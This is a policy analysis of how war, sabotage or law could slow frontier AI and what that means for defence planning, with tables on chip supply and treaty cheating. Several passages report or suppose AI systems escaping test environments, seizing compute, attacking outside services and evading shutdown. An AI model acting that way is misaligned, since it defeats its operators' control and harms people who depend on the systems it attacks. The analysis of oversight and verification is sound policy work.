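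A financial collapse would not slow everyone equally, so analysts assessing the threat have to consider who funds each side's research. If American developers fell to a quarter of their old pace for the two years of the storyline, Chinese developers running at half pace would still be behind at the end, but they would catch up long before then if Beijing kept them at full speed.

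## War that cuts off the supply of AI chips

A war over Taiwan could close most of the chip factories that matter to AI, whereas a financial crash would leave them standing and ready for new orders. Taiwan is a self-governing island about 100 miles off the coast of China, which claims it. It controls more than 90% of the world's supply of the most advanced chips, according to Thornhill's *The chips chokehold that could end the investment boom* (2026). Western data centres and guided weapons depend on these chips.

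### Where AI chips come from

Making an AI chip takes several steps, and very few companies can do each one. ASML in the Netherlands builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC uses these machines to make logic chips, which do the calculations. Three other firms make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory into a working AI chip. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (Akimitsu, 2026) gives the current shares.

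| Step | Main supplier | Share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML | 100% |
| Most advanced logic chips | Factories in Taiwan | 92% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | 100% between them |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | China | 99% |

Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing these inputs altogether, since a higher price would do little harm. If gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would raise that cost by only 0.1%, but a factory with no gallium could not make the chip at all. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. The ban did not show what would happen if TSMC lost its supply, because it applied to exports to the United States and most AI chips come from Taiwan.

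Chipmakers are building factories outside Taiwan. Jacobs's *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* reports that TSMC has committed more than $50 billion to three plants in Arizona and agreed to add four more by 2028. Samsung is building two in Texas, and Intel is expanding in Arizona. Together, these projects should raise American capacity for chips of all kinds by about half by 2030, to roughly 10% of world output. In Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026), Taiwan's economy minister says the United States is unlikely to catch up with TSMC's capacity on the island. He has an interest in his country remaining indispensable, but the figures support him.

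Packaging is just as important, because a logic chip made in Arizona can't be used for AI until it is packaged with memory. In June 2026 TSMC signed a ten-year deal with the packaging firm Amkor to do more of this work in the United States, but nearly all of it still happens in Taiwan.

### How a blockade would work

China could stop chip production by blockading Taiwan's gas imports, without attacking any factories. Gas shipped in by sea generates 30 to 40% of Taiwan's electricity, and TSMC uses about 8% of the island's power. Taiwan's government could cut off households and other businesses first to keep the chip factories running. Finished chips are light enough to export by air, so to stop exports China would have to close the airspace as well as the ports.

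A shooting war would probably destroy much of the chip industry, whichever side caused the damage. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China would probably gain little by capturing the factories, because much of TSMC's advantage lies in its engineers' knowledge and they might refuse to cooperate. The post cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world processor production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

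The first estimate looks too optimistic for AI chips. A rival might match TSMC's technique in 20 months, but matching its output would require new factories, which take four to five years. The second estimate would hold only if the richest countries failed for over a decade to rebuild an industry they badly needed. A planner might reasonably assume about a year of severe shortage after a blockade that left the factories intact, and three to five years if the war destroyed them.

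A blockade would slow AI much sooner than a crash would. Developers would run out of new chips within months, and data centres due to open that year would stand empty.

When the post appeared, traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. These figures probably exclude blockades. The post suggests that 22% may be a little high, but even half the estimated risk would justify some spending on precautions.

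### How long the installed chips would last

Chips already in data centres outside the war zone would keep working. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that an AI chip lasts only a few years. But owners often retire chips because better ones are on sale. In a blockade, they would run the old ones until they broke.

The table starts with 100 units of computing power. It assumes no new chips arrive, no attack destroys any, and the same proportion fails every year. The three failure rates are also assumptions. The last row shows the world's stock without a war if it had kept growing 2.5-fold a year, about the recent pace of chip sales.

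| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% fail each year | 95 | 90 | 86 |
| 10% fail each year | 90 | 81 | 73 |
| 20% fail each year | 80 | 64 | 51 |
| No war | 250 | 625 | 1,563 |

The lost growth matters far more than the broken chips. If 10% of chips failed each year, the world would have 81 units after two years, about an eighth of the 625 that developers had expected.

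A small supply of new chips could stop the stock from shrinking. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, new chips add about 150 units to an initial 100. If factories outside Taiwan supplied 8% of those new units, in line with their share of advanced logic, they would add 12 in the first year and more than replace the ten that failed. They would need memory and packaging, and phone makers and arms manufacturers would bid for the same production lines.

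Governments would then have to decide who got the remaining computing power. Suppose that before the war 40 units went to training and experiments, 55 to civilian use and 5 to military use. Military demand doubles in each of the first two years and then levels off, civilian use falls by 5 units a year, and training and experiments get whatever is left.

| | Total | Military use | Civilian use | Training and experiments |
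|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 100 | 5 | 55 | 40 |
| After 1 year | 90 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| After 2 years | 81 | 20 | 45 | 16 |
| After 3 years | 73 | 20 | 40 | 13 |

The stock falls by about a quarter but training falls by two-thirds, because a laboratory can postpone an experiment more easily than a hospital or an air defence headquarters can do without its software. A government that thought a better model would win the war might protect training instead. Keeping training at 40 units would leave civilian users with 13 after three years, less than a quarter of what they had. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) argues that the shortage already gives Washington more reason to put every chip to its highest-value use. In a war, officials would have to decide within weeks which uses those were.

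Frontier progress would slow sharply in the first case, but armed forces could still expand their existing uses of AI. Even if a lack of experiments halved the past pace of algorithmic progress, each chip would do 2.8 times as much of today's work after two years. The surviving 81 units would then do as much of that work as 229 do now.

### The "Open Frontier" scenario

In "Open Frontier", the second of the Government Office for Science's two slowdown scenarios, AI progress slows after 2028 as conflict disrupts supply chains and makes compute scarce. AI in 2030 is as capable as in the first scenario, "Slow Burn", and both score 1 out of 5 for capability. For security, "Open Frontier" scores 2 and "Slow Burn" scores 4.

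This scenario differs in who has the models. Companies that can't get enough compute for the best proprietary models switch to open-weight ones, which are cheaper and need less compute. The leading developers' share prices fall, investment drops, and safety research suffers. By 2030 open-weight models have nearly caught up with proprietary ones, and anyone can retrain them to remove their safeguards. States and criminal groups use AI to run cyber campaigns that last for weeks, and defences generally can't keep up. Occasionally an operator loses control of a system, which then gathers resources and evades attempts to shut it down.

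Military AI also spreads quickly. Many surveillance and target-selection processes that used to take hours now take seconds. People still approve the results, but an officer who receives a new target list every few seconds can't check much of it. Most countries outside the United States and Europe build on Chinese AI, so a Western force deploying abroad might need a port that runs on Chinese models.

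The scenario mentions conflict in East Asia but doesn't specify who is fighting or how long the war lasts, and it doesn't explain how Chinese developers get enough chips to catch up. They might catch up because the leading developers have stopped advancing, as they would at a technical ceiling. The comparison with "Slow Burn" is still useful because it shows that two slowdowns of the same size could leave a defence ministry facing very different threats.

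### What the war with Iran damaged

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran retaliated against data centres within days. Drones directly struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Water from the firefighting did further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

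Amazon divides each region into at least three zones so that the others can take over if one fails. But all the zones in a region lie within 100 kilometres of each other, and their fences and guards cannot stop a drone. Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, which made the whole region unavailable. In September Amazon said it could not restore access there or in one of its three Emirati zones, according to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere between the two attacks. Some of the rest lost data.

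These were ordinary cloud sites, so the attacks did not measurably slow frontier AI, but the attacks may still affect where companies build. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that OpenAI, which was to be the first tenant of a planned five-gigawatt complex in the Emirates, had still not signed its lease. AI data centres are larger and far more expensive than the sites Iran hit. The Emirates is considering putting some of its AI sites underground.

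The war also closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping, which blocked about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium, which chip factories use to cool silicon wafers. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose about 70%. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) judged in April that the disruption would probably not interrupt chip production. TSMC spent less than 3% of its 2024 revenue on electricity, so it could pay far more for power, and chipmakers could outbid other buyers of helium. Global chip sales kept growing rapidly through the middle of the year, which suggests that this judgement was right.

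The disruption in Hormuz, however, is a poor guide to what a blockade of Taiwan would do. It made inputs more expensive for an industry that could afford them, while a blockade would cut off the supply of the chips themselves.

### Sabotage of a rival's AI

Iran attacked data centres to hurt an enemy's services, but a state might also do it to stop a rival's research. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that great powers would sabotage any rival that seemed about to build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the methods they had in mind, from cyberattacks on data centres to strikes on their power supply. The three called the standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, because each side would hold back for fear that the other would sabotage its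 computers.

RAND, an American research organisation that works on defence, has published several objections. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields and with no obvious threshold, so neither country could know when to strike. Two governments watching each other for a danger they could not define might easily start a war by mistake.

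The objection about hundreds of targets is weaker than it looks, because frontier training happens at a small number of very large sites. A saboteur could badly delay one developer by disabling a few of them or by quietly corrupting its training runs. The second objection is stronger, because an intelligence agency would have to judge a rival's secret models from outside and then decide whether to risk a war based on that judgment. Even METR, which could test Claude Opus 4.6 directly, measured the model's time horizon only very roughly.

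Sabotage would do much more lasting harm during a blockade than in peacetime, when a developer could replace a destroyed data centre in one to two years. If attacks destroyed 15% of the world's chips at the start of a blockade and 10% of the remainder failed each year, 69% of the original chips would be left after two years. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that American data centres are becoming more valuable targets for physical attack as government agencies come to rely on AI.

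### A blockade in 2028

A war over Taiwan would bring the slowdown and the fighting at the same time, whereas a technical ceiling or a crash would probably give armed forces some peacetime to adjust.

For planning purposes, suppose China announces in October 2028 that it will inspect every ship and aircraft bound for Taiwan. Gas tankers turn back, and by December TSMC has shut most of its production lines. The US government directs chips and computing power to its own forces. In February an ally of China mines the approaches to two European ports.

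The navy has already scrapped its crewed minehunters, and the uncrewed replacements are not due until 2032. It has six prototypes that work on clear, sandy seabeds. The contractor could build more, but each needs processors that missile manufacturers also want, and the government puts missiles first. The contractor's engineers have also lost most of their access to the AI model that was helping them write the control software, because its American developer has orders to serve the Pentagon first. If the navy had kept three of its old minehunters as a hedge, they would now be more useful than all the prototypes.

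Akimitsu's point about costs suggests that the navy could also stockpile processors, which would be cheap because they make up a small part of the price of a boat or a missile. If they were 1% of the price of each boat, a navy with 100 boats could buy spares for all of them for the price of one boat. It could not protect a data centre this way, because chips make up much of a data centre's cost.

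### Unequal losses and the incentive to fight

Losing Taiwan's chips would hurt the United States more than China in one respect. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* explains that nearly all American AI computing power comes from TSMC, as China's once did. China now makes more of its own chips, in factories that would be hard to stop without bombing the mainland. But the United States would start with many more installed chips and would stop selling any to China.

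Invented figures can illustrate how these effects might balance. Suppose the United States has 100 units and gets no new ones, while China has 20 and makes 5 in the first year, with output growing by half each year. If 10% of chips fail annually on both sides, after three years the United States has 73 units and China has about 37, up from a fifth of the American total to half. The American lead would mostly survive a short war but shrink steadily in a long one.

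This gives China a weak reason to attack if it believes that American AI is about to become militarily decisive. The blockade would leave American data centres running, so China's relative position would improve only gradually, while its economy would suffer enormous damage. If AI had already slowed down for some other reason, the motive would be even weaker. But China has much older reasons for wanting Taiwan, and war could come whatever happens in AI.

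Taiwan's chips also give the United States a strong reason to defend it. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* calls this the island's "silicon shield". New factories in Arizona would protect the American economy in a war but could make the United States less willing to defend Taiwan, since it would have less to lose. For now, the larger risk may be coercion. China could seize an outlying island or begin a partial blockade, then offer to stop in return for looser export controls or access to TSMC's output. American officials might accept, and any threat assessment that assumed China would stay short of chips would then be wrong, even without a war.

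### RAND's case for riding it out

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prepare for dangerous events on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They think an all-out race is dangerous because it rests on the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose that the country make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, however quickly AI advances, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

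Spare power supplies and dispersed data centres suit planning for a slowdown because they are useful whether AI speeds up or stalls. Mazarr recommends similar measures, including concealing and hardening AI sites, and compares them to Cold War nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. An attacker that could not destroy a rival's ability to respond had little reason to attack. The Pentagon has begun to apply part of this thinking. According to Defense.info, its next cloud contract should extend AI to units in contested areas, but the department has yet to apply the same approach fully to AI data centres.

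*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a related argument about AI accidents and misuse rather than war. A country that gains 100 units of benefit a year from AI but loses 40 to such incidents does worse than one that gains 80 and loses 10. Some preparations for these incidents, such as practising how to work when AI systems fail, would also help in a blockade.

An anonymous blog post, *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), praises the Rideout strategy but objects that AGI is poorly defined, which matters less for a strategy meant to work at any level of AI. It also argues that AI able to improve itself could make an early lead decisive. In that case resilience might only delay defeat, and Mazarr accepts that a single clear threshold would change the analysis. A slowdown makes this danger less pressing, but a new method could end the slowdown suddenly.

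The third objection, that nuclear weapons are a poor comparison, is the most serious in practice. A gigawatt data centre needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see, whereas a submarine can hide its missiles for months. Splitting the data centre into smaller sites makes it harder to destroy but slows training, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Dispersal works much better for running finished models, each of which can fit on a few machines.

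Smaller allies can afford to stockpile spare chips because they mostly need to run models, not train them. A navy that owned 1,000 AI chips would need about 300 spares to keep them all running through a three-year blockade if 10% failed each year. At $40,000 each, the spares would cost $12 million.

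## A slowdown imposed by law or agreed between states

Governments could slow AI deliberately if they thought it was becoming too dangerous. Neither the United States nor China had done so by December 2026, but in the second half of that year the heads of the leading AI companies took up the idea, and the American and Chinese presidents began to discuss the risks.

### From the July letter to the November elections

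In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test system, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, according to the Washington think tank IFP. One target was Hugging Face, a site where programmers share code. On July 28th, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The programmer Simon Willison put the number of signatures at 1,324. The employees warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

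The open letter's signatories wanted "the option to buy time" and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that this won them support, because people could sign without agreeing on when to use the option. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By that evening, almost 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with about 3% of OpenAI's.

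On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was a fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He wanted independent evaluators inside every frontier company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments, with training continuing throughout.

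Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. But the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax".

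On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place. He also urged Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a matching international pause. Representative Greg Casar sponsored the bill in the House. The magazine Reason reported in November that it would also outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits.

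Xi arrived in Washington that same day. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House account, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms both points for the Chinese side. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but they set no limits on AI development. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

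Four days after the summit, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. It set no limit on the pace of AI development. "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," they wrote, in the text quoted by IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will control them from January 2027. A law to slow AI would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center did not expect the elections to change Beijing's approach much, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the United States and China would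 exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that people should take part in any military decision made with AI. Trump's public position on regulation was less clear. He told the other leaders there that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). But he later told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026).

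That month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed an American law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but called a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Casar, who had sponsored a pause, named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the new Congress. The campaigners and the companies come closest to agreeing on a limit of this kind.

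Government limits on automated AI research might not produce a slowdown. IFP proposes that governments define which kinds of automated research are dangerous and, once a company crosses a threshold, steer its chips and staff towards safety work or towards getting existing AI into use. AI could still improve much faster than today under such a scheme, and there would be a slowdown only if the limit held progress below the present rate. The best models' time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. If automated research would have cut that to one month and a law held it at three, a defence ministry would still face faster progress than it does now.

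### One country slows alone

If the United States slows and China keeps its present pace, each month of delay shortens the American lead by a month. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The American lead in released models is probably seven to nine months, so a delay of even one year would erase it. Trump says the lead is "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". If he is right, the United States could delay longer than most estimates suggest and still keep its lead, although he gives the lead as a reason not to slow at all.

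The lead might last longer than this calculation suggests, because Chinese developers learn partly by distilling American models and would have less to copy. It would also last longer if China had fewer chips, so IFP recommends tighter export controls to gain time.

Suppose AI agents shut down hospital computers across several American states in late 2028. The next president signs a law in March 2029 that halves the pace of American frontier development for two years. China praises the decision but does not slow its own development. If Chinese developers start nine months behind, they catch up in September 2030 and are three months ahead when the law expires.

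American forces would keep everything they already had. They might gain at first, because developers with spare chips would sell more capacity to run existing models. Cyber defence would suffer first, since Chinese models would start to find weaknesses that American ones could not. The navy waiting for its uncrewed minehunters would get the control software later, and almost certainly could not buy the better Chinese model instead. Congress could limit the damage with a clause suspending the law if Chinese models came within, for example, three months of American ones. In this storyline, that clause would suspend the law in March 2030, a year after it took effect.

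A badly designed law would hurt the armed forces more. IFP warns that without preparation, a public backlash could lead to something like a broad ban on new data centres. Such a ban would slow research, but it would also limit the computing capacity available to run existing models, which armed forces need far more than new ones.

### The argument about unilateral disarmament

On the day Sanders introduced the bill, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, said in a speech that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The phrase makes sense only if better frontier models bring a military advantage, China would not slow down too, and the United States could not catch up later.

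Stanley's evidence of military advantage was mostly about how many people use AI. Up to two million people a week now use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for frontier models, compared with perhaps 80,000 who used AI across the whole department before. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how a marginal lead in frontier models turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances matter too. The number of users doesn't settle that question, because many of them would do nearly as well with last year's model. The best answer is cyber operations, where a better model can find a flaw that a weaker one misses, and exploiting it doesn't require building a factory. Bessent made a similar argument in November, when he called American laboratories at the frontier the best defence against attacks that use Chinese models. A lead of a few months matters much less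 for ships and missiles.

Trump makes a stronger claim, that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI, short for super intelligence, is the administration's name for AI). This could be true only if AI were powerful enough to outweigh everything else a country has. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control such a system.

There is good reason to doubt that China would slow down because America did. China is behind and has an obvious motive to use the time to catch up, and the Global Times's reaction was hostile. But no one has tested how China would respond to a proposal that both countries slow on equal terms. Amodei's plan combines talks with strict controls on chip exports, and the Commerce Department tightened those controls three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

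The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model of such a race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on how far apart the rivals are, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control of AI would be, and whether the prize exists at all. Both rivals may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader may pause while the follower sprints. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when its chip supply is cut. If this is right, telling Beijing about accidents like the one at OpenAI may do more to slow China than withholding chips. Stanley's phrase does not really answer the July letter, which asked for an international effort. The phrase would be a better objection to the Sanders–Casar bill if Congress passed it without a matching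 agreement abroad.

Past evidence seems to give little support to the claim that a country that slows down cannot catch up. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders with far fewer chips, and the United States would keep its chips and engineers during a slowdown. The counterargument is that automated research could change this pattern. If each model builds the next, the country with the better model also improves faster, and the gap widens every month. In August, IFP found the evidence for this mixed. Anthropic's own tests showed capabilities growing faster than before, but Epoch AI's showed no acceleration. METR's findings in October were closer to Anthropic's.

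Losing a few months matters most if AI research is about to start accelerating on its own, which is also when the letter's signatories think a slowdown would be most necessary. The Pentagon and the signatories therefore rely on much the same forecast. A slowdown of a few months would make little difference to the United States if that forecast is wrong. If it is right, slowing alone is dangerous, but so is winning a race to build something nobody can control. The Pentagon's argument is a good case against a long unilateral slowdown, but it gives no reason to refuse a joint one, provided each country could tell whether the other was keeping its word.

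### Rivals slow together

In one storyline for a joint slowdown, AI agents from an American and a Chinese company escape within weeks of each other in 2028 and disrupt container ports in both countries. That autumn the two governments agree to halve the pace of frontier development for three years. They register their AI chips and admit inspectors to the largest data centres.

If the United States and China both complied, the balance between them would hardly change, and China would stay nine months of progress behind. Developers in countries outside the agreement could catch up, but most of them buy chips that the United States can withhold. Armed forces would compete more on how well they used existing AI. They would also find it easier to rent computing power and hire engineers, since frontier research would need less of both. The navy could run as many copies of its current model as it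 could afford, but in 2032 it would still have no software good enough for a cluttered seabed.

China would want something in return for accepting second place for three years, and looser chip controls are the obvious demand. Amodei wants the United States to maintain those controls. Every extra chip would help the Chinese armed forces run more AI immediately and make it easier for China to break the agreement later.

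### What inspectors could count

Amodei's essay, as summarised by The New Indian Express, sets out four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The more ambitious levels are harder to check.

Inspectors would do best to start with chips, because so few factories make them. They could register each chip at the factory, check later that it was where its owner said it was, and investigate any that had gone missing. They would have trouble with chips sold before registration began, and with Chinese factories unless Beijing let them in. Power use is easy to observe at the largest sites, but a smaller site could escape notice. One with 10,000 chips, each using 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, would draw 15 megawatts, about as much as a large factory.

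Large training runs are harder to count. According to The New Indian Express, a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Inspectors would need equipment inside the building that could tell the two apart without revealing the model. Much of that equipment is still at the research stage, so IFP wants the United States to fund prototypes, test them on real hardware and build one fully verifiable data centre.

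Nobody can count improvements to algorithms. At the past pace of algorithmic progress, a model that needs a whole giant data centre today would need a twentieth of one in about three years, which would be much easier to hide. A fixed limit on compute would therefore allow more capable models every year. Amodei took the SALT agreements of the 1970s as a model for the speed limit, and they had the same weakness. The first, in 1972, capped missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not warheads, so both sides fitted more warheads to each missile.

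### How much warning a breach would give

How much warning other states get depends on how a country cheats. A new gigawatt data centre takes a year or two to build, and satellites would probably spot it long before it opened. If a country secretly switched a declared data centre from serving customers to training, inspectors with good equipment might notice within days, but outsiders might take months. If it cheated by improving its algorithms or stealing a rival's model weights, the breach could stay secret until someone used the result.

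The table estimates how much progress a side that cheated would gain before the other side matched its pace. The gain is measured in months of progress at the pace before the agreement. The estimates assume that the honest side takes three months to return to full speed after discovering the breach.

| | Discovery after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agreed to half pace, cheat returns to the old pace | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
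| Both agreed to half pace, cheat reaches twice the old pace | 9 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| Both agreed to stop, cheat continues at the old pace | 6 | 9 | 15 |

With a nine-month lead, the United States could stay ahead after a Chinese breach in the top row, even if the breach took a year to discover. China would be much worse off if the Americans cheated, because it would start nine months behind and fall further back. A complete stop doubles the reward for cheating compared with a slowdown to half pace, so a milder agreement might last longer. The middle row is the most worrying because, if automated research allowed a cheat to double its old speed, even discovery after three months would come too late to save a seven-month lead. These figures overstate the gains from cheating, since a cheat would have to do its research in secret with fewer chips and people.

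### The test ban of 1963

Nuclear powers faced a similar problem with weapons tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 under an informal moratorium with no inspections. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and two days later it exploded a device. Soviet engineers must have been preparing for some time. Over the next two months they carried out dozens of tests, including the largest explosion people have ever set off. The Americans managed an underground test within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union resumed.

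Negotiators then tried to ban all nuclear tests by treaty. Instruments could detect an explosion in the air from thousands of miles away, but they could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets offered two or three. They could not agree, so the Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It allowed any party to withdraw with three months' notice and created no inspectorate.

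The treaty worked within those limits, and none of the three countries has tested a weapon in the atmosphere since. But the United States and the Soviet Union later carried out more than a thousand underground tests, and France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

The AI equivalent would ban giant new training sites, which satellites can see, but not restrict research in existing buildings. Such a treaty would be fairly easy to enforce and would slow only the part of AI progress that depends on scale. AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear testing in one respect, because an atmospheric test leaves radioactive debris that aircraft can collect, while a training run leaves nothing comparable. Hidden research also needs fewer chips every year. But AI inspectors could trace chips from the few factories that make them, an advantage nuclear inspectors did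 not have.

### Exempting the armed forces

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground nuclear tests, so weapons laboratories could continue their work. An AI agreement could similarly limit civilian developers but exempt military work, and defence ministries would probably ask for that exemption.

Nothing the United States and China agreed in 2026 restrains military AI development. Bessent said of the Shenzhen understanding that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", but he did not define "major" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). An officer who approves a list of targets every few seconds might satisfy this condition. The understanding also lets both countries make the underlying AI as capable as they like. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an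 Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the US military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd.

Suppose the 2028 agreement covers only civilian work, because neither defence ministry would accept anything else. Within a year the Pentagon is paying two developers to continue at full speed on secure sites, and many of their best researchers have moved there. China makes similar arrangements. By late 2030 the public has seen two years of slow progress, but the frontier, which now includes secret models, has not slowed.

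For military planners this is probably the worst of the three forms. Intelligence analysts now learn much about foreign AI from released models, published papers and test scores, and much of that would disappear. Each side would assume that the other's secret models were better than they were. Costs would rise, because a classified programme has no commercial customers to share the bill. Outside evaluators would find it much harder to get access, so an accident like OpenAI's could happen on a military network without independent observers. The navy would probably get nothing, because the Americans would share their classified models with few allies, if any.

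A narrower exemption would do less harm. Armed forces could run existing models and adapt them to military tasks, using no more chips than they had declared, but could not train models more capable than the agreement allowed. Inspectors could count the chips entering and leaving a military site without seeing what they computed. They would still need to confirm that the chips inside were not training a new frontier model, and a defence ministry would resist that check most.

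### Work for defence and intelligence agencies

In 1963 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the test ban on four conditions: that the country keep testing underground, maintain its laboratories, stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere and get better at detecting Soviet tests. Under an AI agreement, the defence ministry would likewise have to keep a research team and a reserve of chips ready to return to full speed. In the top row of the table, a cheat caught after six months would gain 3.5 months of progress instead of 4.5 if the team needed one month to return to full speed instead of three.

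Intelligence agencies would do most of the detection. IFP recommends that American agencies collect more intelligence on foreign AI development and find ways to monitor compute without foreign cooperation. They could track chip purchases, electricity use and the activities of AI researchers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Analysts should likewise investigate if dozens of well-known AI researchers stop publishing and move to the same small town.

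Counter-intelligence would matter just as much. A country that stole a frontier model's weights could gain months of progress without a large training run, so each side would have to protect its own developers as well as watch the other's. IFP wants the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to agree on security standards for weights and test them in a government facility. Some inspectors would be spies, so defence ministries would also have to prepare their own sites for inspection.

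The incident channel needs staff at all hours who can tell an escaped AI agent from a deliberate attack. If Chinese AI agents broke into an American naval network, the duty officer in Washington might have an hour to decide whether to believe Beijing's explanation. The two sides should practise handling such incidents, and connect the AI channel to the military one they agreed to strengthen in September.

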